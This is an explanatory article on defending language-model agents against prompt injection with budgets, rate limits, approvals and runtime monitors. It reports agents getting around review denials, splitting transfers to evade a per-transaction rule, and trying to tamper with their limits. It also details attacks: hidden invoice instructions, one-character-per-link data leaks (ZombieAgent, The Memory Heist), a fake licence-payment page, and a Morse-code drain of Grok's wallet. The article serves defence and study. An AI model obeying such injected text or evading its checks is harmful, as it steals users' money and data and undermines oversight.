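# Limiting the actions of language-model agents that read untrusted text: budgets, rate limits and approvals against prompt injection

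## Agents, injected instructions and the kinds of limit

Software engineers now use "agent" to mean a program in which a language model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Companies sell agents that answer email, write code, fill in web forms and buy things. To do this work, an agent must read untrusted text, meaning text written by someone other than its user or its operator (whoever set the agent up). Someone can place instructions in that text, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

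Developers train models to ignore injected instructions, with growing success. They also put limits around the model, such as budgets, rate limits and approvals, to reduce the damage if it follows an injected instruction anyway. These limits matter most when the damage comes from repetition, as with forty small payments that each look ordinary.

### The agent loop

Take an assistant that looks after one person's email. It can read the mailbox, send messages, pay invoices and fetch web pages. The user types "deal with this morning's mail", and then:

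1. The program assembles one long text out of the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
2. The model reads that text and writes a tool call, which is a request for one action and consists of a tool and its arguments. The first call will probably be "read mail", with today's date as the argument.
3. Ordinary code outside the model carries out the call.
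4. The program adds the result, in this case the full text of eleven new emails, to the end of the long text.
5. The model reads everything again, old and new, and writes the next tool call. It may fetch a page that one email links to, or pay an invoice, or answer a colleague's question.

The loop runs until the model writes a reply with no tool call, or until the program stops it. A session is one continuous run of the loop.

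The model only writes requests, which ordinary code carries out and can also refuse. A runtime monitor is trusted code outside the model that checks every tool call and can deny it. An injected instruction that changes the model's requests cannot change the monitor, as long as the agent has no tool that reaches the monitor's code or settings.

### How a stranger's words become instructions

Suppose one of the eleven emails is an invoice from a supplier the user has never dealt with. Below the invoice, an attacker has written in white type on a white background that the balance is due in forty parts and that the assistant should pay 50 dollars to a certain account for each. The user never sees this paragraph, but the program includes it in the long text that the model reads. If the attack works, the next forty tool calls are payments.

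This is an indirect injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term for malicious instructions in third-party content that are meant to redirect an agent beyond the user's request. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the higher-priority instructions of the system or its developer. The email assistant's owner mostly has to worry about indirect injections, which scale well for the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

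Databases can prevent a similar problem by receiving a command and its data through separate channels, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. A language model instead receives a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) containing the operator's rules, the user's request and the stranger's invoice. The program marks which part came from whom, but the marks are tokens too. How reliably the model follows them depends on its training, because no mechanism enforces them.

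Training can make a model highly resistant to injected instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and in the company's own tests the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But training cannot give the model a simple rule to follow, because the user wants the assistant to act on what strangers write. If a plumber's email asks for a reply by noon, for example, that is a legitimate reason to reply by noon. An assistant that ignored every emailed request would be safe but useless, so the model has to judge which requests fall within its job, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgement. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the security company Gray Swan, has warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds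 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Four kinds of limit

A per-action control allows or denies a tool call based on that call alone, with no record of earlier calls. For the email assistant, it might be a cap of 50 dollars per payment or a list of web addresses the agent may fetch pages from.

A budget caps a running total of money, tokens, calls or uses of one permission. A budget on the model bill guards against denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the victim's costs for model and tool use.

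A rate limit caps how many actions may happen within a stated period, such as three payments a day.

An approval is a decision by a person or a second model that lets a pending action go ahead. OpenAI uses both forms. In its coding product Codex, a second model reviews certain commands before they run outside the agent's sandbox, the walled-off area where it normally works. This protocol is named Auto-review. For office and browser work, OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. In tests full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Those tests measured the agent's own mistakes more than deliberate attacks. A confirmation policy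 is also text in the model's input and, like all such text, works only if the model follows it. A runtime monitor that holds every payment until the user presses a button works even if the model ignores its instructions.

### A check without memory cannot hold a total

A per-action control allows or denies each tool call based only on the call itself, so if it allows a call once, it will allow the same call every time. If the call costs *c* and the user wants to keep total cost within *T*, an attacker can exceed that limit by getting the agent to repeat the call more than *T*/*c* times. A per-action control therefore can't enforce any limit on total cost unless it denies every call that costs anything.

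In the invoice example, a cap of 50 dollars per payment would block a single payment of 2,000 dollars but allow forty payments of 50 dollars, which add up to the same amount. If the user lowers the cap to 5 dollars, the attacker needs four hundred payments to take the same sum. Making that many payments would be tedious for a person, but a program can easily do it in a loop.

To enforce a budget, the monitor must also track the sum *s* that the agent has already spent. It allows a payment of *c* only if *s* + *c* is at most the budget *B*. If *B* is 200 dollars, the monitor allows four 50-dollar payments and blocks the fifth, and the attacker can't get more than 200 dollars however they split the invoice. This kind of guarantee is well suited to formal proof. A rate limit of three payments a day gives a weaker guarantee, because it allows 150 dollars a day until someone intervenes. The forty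 payments would finish on the fourteenth day, which gives the user two weeks to check a bank statement.

Real checks are less rigid than *f*, but the argument also applies to a check that is itself a language model and may give different verdicts on the same call. An agent can resend a denied call, and if the check allows it with probability *q*, *n* tries produce about *nq* payments, which also grows without limit. Models sometimes retry without an attacker prompting them. When OpenAI started agents just after an Auto-review denial, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by resending much the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to.

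The user's bank balance or credit limit usually caps an agent's total spending already. But a bank sets a credit limit with the customer's income in mind, and that limit may be a hundred times what the user would want an email assistant to spend in a morning.

Whether an approval step limits the total depends on what the approver sees. A person who sees a request to pay 50 dollars, with no mention of the thirty payments before it, is in the same position as *f* and may well approve it for the same reason. If the request instead reads "payment 31, total so far 1,500 dollars", the person is enforcing a budget by hand. Similarly, a budget of *B* that resets with each session allows a total of *mB* over *m* sessions.

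None of this helps against harm that takes only one call. A single forwarded email may contain everything an attacker wanted, and no spending budget would stop it. A spending cap also doesn't stop repeated actions that cost almost nothing, such as leaking a secret one letter at a time through permitted links. To catch that kind of leak, the monitor has to count page fetches.

### How often injections succeed

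How much effort an operator should put into such limits depends on how often models obey injected instructions. The main public measure comes from Gray Swan, which runs open competitions in which people write injections against leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on one of these competitions. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. Gray Swan builds a benchmark from the competition entries by removing duplicates and keeping attacks that transferred well between models. An attack counts as a success when the agent takes a harmful and irreversible action, such as stealing or destroying data or making an unwanted payment.

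Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the rates for Opus 5 were 0.4% and 4.8%. Unlike the July run, the September run had Anthropic's blocking classifiers switched on, which send some requests to an older model. But the new attacks are the most likely reason the rates at least doubled in under two months.

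| Model | Source and date | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, July 2026 | 0.2% | | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September 2026 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, September 2026 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September 2026 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, September 2026 | | | 27.0% |
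| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026 | | | 8.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection. The type of work also greatly affects the success rate. Injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases where it operated a computer through the screen, in 0.3% of coding cases, and in none where it used tool calls like the email assistant's.

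Newer figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results for 78 models that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.1 had a lower rate in September, 1.0%, but Gray Swan renews its attacks regularly, so the December test was probably harder.

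### Why fifteen attempts are not fifteen times one

If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 5 in July, with *p* = 0.002 and *n* = 15, that gives about 3.0%, but the reported figure was 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even a true single-attempt rate of 0.15%, which rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

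The gap between predicted and measured attack success rates is wider for older models. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that model's rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula for independent attempts predicts 38% for ten and over 99% for a hundred.

Attempts are not independent because scenarios differ. Attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and never in others, and further attempts at a scenario where one has already succeeded add nothing to the count. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in scenario *i*, the figure Gray Swan reports for *n* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n* over the scenarios. Because that curve flattens as *p*ᵢ rises, the average can never be higher than what the formula gives for the mean of the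 *p*ᵢ. An invented example comes close to the July numbers. Suppose attacks never succeed in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeed 5.6% of the time in the last one. The mean success rate for a single attempt is 0.2%. After 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success in the vulnerable scenario is 58%, which gives an average of 2.1% over all 28 scenarios.

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, show how uneven the ground can be. In a constrained coding environment the attack failed 200 times out of 200. Against the same model operating a computer through the screen, it succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached practically 100% long before. (78.6% is 11 out of 14 and 57.1% is 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14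 scenarios, so these figures probably count the scenarios that broke at least once.)

The formula happens to work for Fable 5.1. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. From that rate, the formula predicts 1.05% for 15 attempts, close to the reported 1.0%. The formula miscounts repeated successes, but successes were so rare here that there was hardly any repetition.

The risk to a user who runs one assistant therefore depends on what that assistant does each day. An attacker who keeps trying will soon succeed if the work resembles a scenario that is easy to attack, but may never succeed if it resembles a hard one. The user cannot tell from the published averages which kind of scenario applies.

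### Whether robust models make outside limits unnecessary

Some people in the field take these numbers as a sign that prompt injection is starting to be solved. Willison (2026), writing the day after the release, quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found that more exciting than any of its capability scores. The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, based on a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded once Anthropic had switched on auto mode. In auto mode, probes check incoming content for anything that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

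There are good reasons for this view. Gray Swan picks attacks that work, so an ordinary hostile email is weaker than those in the benchmark. Anthropic also notes that real attackers seldom know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected. Limits also inconvenience the user. A 200 dollar budget will eventually block a payment the user wanted, and an assistant that asks permission for everything saves no time. If injections almost never work, the user puts up with this every week to guard against an attack that may never happen.

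Even a low success rate can cause large losses when an attacker makes many attempts. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice to 10,000 inboxes and each assistant obeys with probability 0.1%, the single-attempt rate for Fable 5.1. The attacker can then expect ten successes. Dependence between attempts does not change that expectation, but it makes the outcome vary more, because one wording may fail everywhere and another may work on hundreds of assistants. With only a per-payment cap, ten successes at 2,000 dollars each would cost the victims 20,000 dollars, while a 200 dollar budget for each assistant would reduce the total to 2,000 dollars. Expected loss is the number of readings times the success rate times the loss per success. Better training lowers the success rate and a budget lowers the loss per success, so each is worth having even when the other is good.

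Attackers can also adapt. Gray Swan has an automated attacker, Shade, which learns from its failures. Anthropic reported that when Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 in coding environments rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. With Anthropic's probes on, the stronger attacker still succeeded in 18.21% of attempts and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic rightly calls this test highly permissive, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. The 90.93% doesn't predict how often a criminal would succeed, but it does show that a low success rate for older attacks is weak evidence of how a model will fare against new ones. The same caution applies to Anthropic's September browser test, in which no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. The attacks in its 110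 scenarios were first generated against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Two testers using different attacks have now broken Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the most robust models on the market. The security company PromptArmor says that its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of long office tasks is the only one known to break the model, but Gray Swan's 2.5% result contradicts that.

The model that reads the email may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes pass a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the harder Shade test, every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 was on a request passed to Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Users who run a downloadable model to save money may be nearer to Nemotron's 94.3% than to Gemini's 2.3%.

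There is a reasonable case for relying on the model to resist injection when a single careful user has a top model and a small bank balance. The case is much weaker for an operator with a hundred thousand customers, where some attacks will succeed at any success rate published so far. Even the argument that repeated attempts expose an attacker depends on an outside limit of some kind. Something in the system has to count the attempts, and a check that judges each call separately does not.

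## Data leaked one letter at a time through permitted links

An agent that can only read web pages can still send data out. To fetch a page, it must send the page's full address to the server that hosts it, and the server's owner can log every request. If an injected instruction gets the agent to add the user's phone number to the end of a link to the attacker's server and open it, the attacker can read the number in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the user may notice nothing, because agents also load addresses in the background, for instance to show an image.

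The security company Radware reported an attack of this kind to OpenAI in June 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the attack, which targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. One email with hidden instructions made Deep Research search the user's Gmail for an employee's name and home address and send both out in a single link. The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, barred ChatGPT from modifying URLs. A control on individual actions is enough to stop ShadowLeak, because all the stolen data is in one URL that ChatGPT had to compose itself.

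### ZombieAgent

Under the new rule, ChatGPT opened an address only if it could use it exactly as received, and refused to add anything to it, even when told to. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, bypassed this rule. The attacker's email listed complete addresses on the attacker's server, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the private data, so a name of nine characters, counting the space, took nine visits. Each visit obeyed the rule because ChatGPT copied the address unchanged, and no single address contained anything private. The attacker learned the data from which addresses ChatGPT opened. To keep the characters in order, Radware also prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text.

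The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. The attack could then reach the user's mail, files in connected services such as Google Drive, past chats and stored memories. In one variant, ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same malicious email to each address.

Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16, a date that SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* also gives. Neither account explains what OpenAI changed. Six weeks later, in a post that doesn't mention ZombieAgent, OpenAI described a rule that may be part of the fix. An agent can now open an address automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent looks for another site, or the user sees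 a warning and decides whether to open the address.

The principle had been public for years when the press called the technique new. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, tested a version of ChatGPT that would open an address only if it appeared in the user's prompt. Schwartzman hid a list of addresses, one for each age bracket, in a long piece of code for the user to paste in. ChatGPT revealed the user's age bracket by opening the matching address. A second version of the attack sent a postal code, one digit per visit. At the time, ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses per prompt, which limited the attack to ten characters per prompt. Schwartzman reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme and was told it was not applicable.

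### Links inside pages that Claude had fetched

Claude's chat app adds a summary of the user's past conversations to each new one and can also search the old ones, so it has access to private data whenever it browses. Anthropic knew the risk and restricted the page-fetching tool. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned. Ordinary code outside the model enforced this rule.

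The tool also accepted links that appeared on pages it had already fetched. Anthropic documented this exception publicly when it launched the tool for developers in September 2025, listing earlier fetch results among the permitted sources (quoted in Willison, 2025).

*The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) describes an attack that used the exception. Paul, a developer, built a website that offered Claude a choice of links, one for each letter, with a similar choice on the page behind each link. Claude followed the links to spell out answers to the site's questions about the user. Every visit was permitted because each link appeared on the page Claude had just fetched. The site's server could generate each page after seeing the previous choice, so the letters arrived in order. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a user who checked it in a browser would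 have seen nothing odd.

Paul ran the attack on his own account and extracted his name, his employer and his hometown, which he had never told Claude. According to the blogger dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, Claude inferred the hometown from the name of a high-school hackathon. Deleting the obvious personal details from an assistant's memory is therefore only a partial defence.

Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty, saying its own staff had already found the problem. By mid-July 2026, it had stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

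### How much one visit can carry

When an agent picks one of *L* links, the server's owner learns which of *L* possibilities is true. That is log₂ *L* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Paul's pages had 27 links, one for each letter and one for the hyphen, so each visit could carry up to log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. *N* visits can therefore carry up to about 4.75*N* bits, which is enough to distinguish 27^*N* values, or 14,348,907 for five visits.

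Paul's three answers total 26 characters, counting hyphens for the gaps, or about 124 bits. dyb rounds this up to 30 visits, or 143 bits. ZombieAgent's basic list had 37 addresses, so each visit could carry 5.2 bits, and the nine-character name took 47 bits.

Spelling wastes this capacity, since most strings of letters are not names or towns. Paul's hometown and state took 12 characters to spell, but three visits are enough to pick one town from a numbered list of 19,683. The agent would have to apply such a code correctly, which was hard for ChatGPT in 2024. Schwartzman found that it opened wrong addresses when the scheme became complicated, and had it run a short program to work out the right ones. Agents now routinely write and run code, so this difficulty offers little protection.

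The number of visits an attacker needs depends on how many values the secret could take and how many links the agent can choose from:

| Secret | Possible values | Visits with 27 links | Visits with 1,000 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Six-digit login code | 1 million | 5 | 2 |
| Seven-digit postal code | 10 million | 5 | 3 |
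| 16-digit card number | 10^16 | 12 | 6 |
| 128-bit encryption key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 27 | 13 |

A cap of five visits would have protected most of Paul's data, but an attacker could still have obtained a PIN or a login code. Even with a cap of one, the attacker could learn the answer to an important yes-or-no question, such as whether a company is about to be sold or whether a patient tested positive. A spending limit works better because halving it halves the most the victim can lose. Halving the number of visits halves the number of bits that can leak, but it may not halve the harm, because the attacker can ask for the most valuable bits first.

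The attacker may also choose how many links to offer. With 1,000 links, each visit can leak almost 10 bits, about twice as much as with 27, so a cap on visits doesn't limit the total leak unless the number of links is also capped. Even a single link can leak one bit, depending on whether the agent opens it.

A cap that resets with each message is weaker still. Radware used a shared file to plant rules in ChatGPT's memory that made it read the attacker's email and leak data before answering each new message. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking access to memory once a chat had used a connected service such as Gmail, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and the mail afterwards. With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, a cap of ten visits per message would let this attack leak up to 52 bits each time the user sends a message.

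### Restricting the links or counting the visits

A sequence of *N* visits, each to one of *L* links, can leak at most *N* × log₂ *L* bits, so a defender can reduce either the number of visits or the number of links an attacker can offer. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to restrict the links. Because the leak grows only with the logarithm of *L*, a partial restriction achieves little. For example, cutting the choice from 27 links to 3 still leaves a third of the capacity.

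Anthropic's fix stops attackers from offering Claude a choice of links in fetched pages, which closes the route Paul used, but other routes may remain. An attacker with several pages in the search results could still offer Claude a small choice of links. Schwartzman's addresses reached ChatGPT in text the user had pasted, and a rule that trusts every address in the user's message would allow them.

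OpenAI's fix lets the agent follow only links that the crawler has already visited. It would probably have stopped Paul's site, because leaking ten letters there requires a separate page for each of the 27^10 possible strings, about 200 trillion, and no crawler could have visited them all. A leak that uses one ordinary page per character is harder to block. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for the letters and digits, and that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this gap. The index check makes it unlikely that any single address contains private data, but it checks each address separately and so misses data spelled out over several visits.

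Embrace The Red suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a repeat request never reaches the attacker's server. Either would cause the user almost no inconvenience, but would do little to protect short secrets, because five different links chosen in order from 27 can still distinguish 9,687,600 values, compared with 14.3 million when links can repeat. Longer secrets would need more links. In 2024 ChatGPT refused to open an address twice, so Schwartzman supplied a different address for each digit. Under OpenAI's current rule, an attacker would have to get the extra pages indexed first.

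The two companies' fixes inconvenience users in different ways. With Anthropic's, Claude can open the contents page of a software manual but cannot click through to chapter three. The user has to paste in the link or hope that the search tool finds it. dyb proposes a compromise in which the agent follows links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation, which would require one extra confirmation. This would work well for reading a manual but badly for discovering unfamiliar sites.

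OpenAI's fix leaves most public browsing unchanged, but the user gets a warning when the agent tries to open a page the crawler has not seen. Such pages are likely to include private sharing links and pages made for one customer, such as the status of an order. The user must then decide whether to proceed, and sees only one harmless-looking address at a time. OpenAI rejected a fixed list of trusted sites partly because frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking, and the same could happen here if the crawler misses too many pages. A trusted site may also redirect the agent to an untrusted one, and *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls lists of trusted sites impractical for agents that must draw on many sources.

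A cap on visits leaves the user free to browse any site, but it limits how long a task can run. Five visits may be enough to answer a simple question, but would make Deep Research nearly useless. A cap of 30 would still hamper a long research task, and it would have let through everything Paul extracted. No single cap can both allow long research and prevent leaks, because a legitimate research task can need more visits than a damaging leak.

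Counting visits separately for each site would help somewhat. The monitor could let an agent read two pages on each of 40 sites but stop one that opens 26 pages on an unknown coffee shop's site. An attacker could respond by spreading the links over several domains, which are cheap to register, so the monitor would also need to count total visits to all the sites the user hadn't named.

Developers who build their own agents on Claude have to make this choice themselves. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a manual written before the July fix, recommended limiting leaks by capping the number of fetches, restricting the tool to known sites or switching it off. The cap was optional, with no default, and a later Chinese edition, *網頁擷取工具*, still gives none. The cap also covers only a single turn, so the count restarts with each new user request. The developers' tool still accepts links from fetched pages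 unless the developer turns that source off. It refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or an access key the user hasn't supplied, which would block an attempt to send the whole secret in one link. A password sent through a list like ZombieAgent's would still get through, since each address stands for only one character.

For an agent that holds private data and reads strangers' pages, turning off links from those pages is the better first step, because it can stop even a one-bit leak by that route. A cap is still worth adding to protect long secrets, such as encryption keys, in case an attacker finds another source of links. Revoking the page-fetching tool once the agent has read untrusted text is a stronger option for developers who can do without browsing from then on.

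## Payments that stay under a per-transaction limit

Attackers can use a web page to get money from an agent as well as data. In mid-2026 the security company Zscaler described one such page in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The page posed as the documentation for a fake Python library, requests-secure-v2, and the site's owner had packed it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a software error would find it. Hidden instructions told the agent that the error came from a missing licence key, which it could buy for 3 dollars through a Stripe checkout link or for about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. An agent that paid in ether received a made-up key.

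The owner put the instructions in text positioned far off the visible page and in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. Some agents may trust this data more than ordinary text. The same owner had ten GitHub repositories that linked to sites of this kind. According to SC Media, the pretexts for payment included settling copyright disputes and downloading market analyses.

Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, told it to help developers and decide which tools to use, and tested it with 26 models. The test used no real money and set no spending limits, because Zscaler wanted to measure the worst case. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not report how often each one paid. All four are now well behind the best models.

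Spending limits might not have helped much. In comments to SC Media, Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspected that the attacker chose sums of 1 to 5 dollars to avoid fraud alerts and to "stay well within typical AI agent spending limits". A low price also makes a fake licence more believable, and the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

Nobody has shown that the scam made money from agents. The ether address had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, so Zscaler thinks the attacker may have used it in earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions financial losses, but Zscaler's report records none.

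### One small payment from each of many users

A cap on what each user's agent can spend does not limit the total an attacker can collect from many users. If *n* agents reach the attacker's site, a share *q* of them pay, and each pays *d* dollars, the attacker receives *nqd* dollars. A cap of *B* dollars per user affects this total only if *d* is larger than *B*, so a 50-dollar cap has no effect when the site charges 3 dollars for a licence.

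If the visiting agents ran on Zscaler's 26 models in equal numbers, about 15% would pay, and 100,000 visits would bring in about 46,000 dollars. The true share is probably lower, because newer models resist injections better, but the attacker can compensate by attracting more visits. If users cut their caps to 2 dollars, the attacker could charge 1 dollar but would need three times as many victims to make the same amount.

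The cap still protects each user, since a loss of 3 dollars hardly matters to one person. Only a company that handles payments for many users, such as Stripe or a wallet provider, can see the combined loss. It could limit how much a new payee collects before someone reviews the account. An attacker might respond by opening a separate account for each site, but that takes more work than changing a price.

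The same user can also pay more than once. An agent that starts each coding project in a new session may have no record of buying the licence, and could buy it again whenever the error appears. A budget would stop this only if it carried over between sessions.

### Splitting a payment without an attacker

An agent may split a large payment even when nobody asks it to. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) had models move money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to 1,000 dollars and forbade splitting a larger one to get round the limit. When asked to send 2,000 dollars to Account B as "an internal correction", the model refused and cited the limit if it had no tools. With a transfer tool, it announced that it would make two separate transactions and sent 1,000 dollars twice.

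The experiment, published in March 2026, used two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, with randomness in their output switched off. Each model received 50 requests of each of five kinds, under three conditions, for 1,500 runs in all. In the first condition it had no tools, in the second the bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through, and in the third the bank blocked them. The requests contained no attacks. This is how often each model broke the rules when it had tools:

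| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transfer | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Transfer that requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Transfer with a claimed override from above | 44% | 26% |
| Transfer in an emergency | 12% | 18% |

These rates cover every forbidden transfer, attempted or completed, including single transfers above 1,000 dollars, which a per-transaction cap would block. Yu and colleagues saw agents split payments unprompted "in several instances" but don't give a count.

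Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. When the bank blocked forbidden transfers, the agent responded to the Account B request by trying to send all 2,000 dollars at once. With randomness off and the same text to read, its first call should have been the same as when the bank let transfers through. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports that Llama attempted violations in 82% of the arithmetic cases but completed them in only 41%, and presents the gap as evidence of hidden risk. Since the bank blocked transfers in half of the runs with tools, the completion rate may be exactly half the attempt rate only because of how the paper counted.

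Still, a plain injected request for 2,000 dollars could be enough if the agent works out the split itself. The attacker may not need to know the limit or plan forty payments.

The ban on splitting failed because it was only text in the model's input. Putting the same ban into code would be difficult, because a monitor would record the same two transfers of 1,000 dollars whether the user owed one debt of 2,000 or two debts of 1,000. A cumulative cap doesn't depend on this distinction because it limits the total in either case, but it sometimes blocks payment of a genuine second debt.

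### A monitor that adds up the transfers

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that stores three numbers outside the model: the total sent so far, which starts at 0; the limit, which starts at 500; and the agent's privilege level, which starts at 1. The monitor refuses any transfer that would take the total above the limit. The limit can differ from 500 only if the privilege level is at least 10, and the agent cannot raise its own level.

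In one recorded run, the agent sent 350 and then tried to send 250. The monitor refused the second transfer because the total would have been 600.

Wu and colleagues told the models to push the total towards 600 and suggested splitting, so the test measured the monitor and not the models' own habits. There were 30 tasks of this kind. Another 30 required a single payment of 600, which pushed the agent to tamper with the limit or raise its privilege level, and a final 30 were legitimate payments. For comparison, the team also tried rules that judged each action alone and a second model acting as judge. The table gives the share of the 60 attack tasks that each control stopped:

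| Model making the requests | Rules for single actions | Judge model | Monitor with running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |

A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. For four of the other five, the rules for single actions stopped exactly half of the attacks. Probably every split payment got through and every other attack failed, although the paper gives no breakdown. The Gemini result was much higher, possibly because that model tried to send too much at once, but this is a guess.

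The monitor's perfect score is expected because it enforces the same total that defines a successful split. It also refused none of the legitimate payments. The monitor checks its rules with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. This took 0.44 milliseconds on average, while the judge model took about 15 seconds. For split payments alone, the monitor would need only an addition and a comparison.

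The limit of 500 is supposed to be daily, but the monitor's published rules include no step that resets the total, so anyone who deployed it would have to add one.

### One large transfer from Grok's wallet

Bankr is a service that trades and transfers cryptocurrency in response to plain-language instructions, including posts on X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on X.

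On May 4, 2026, an attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. Grok publicly replied with an instruction for Bankr to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address, and Bankr sent them. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructed the incident from posts on X because the original message had disappeared, and puts the loss at $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time.

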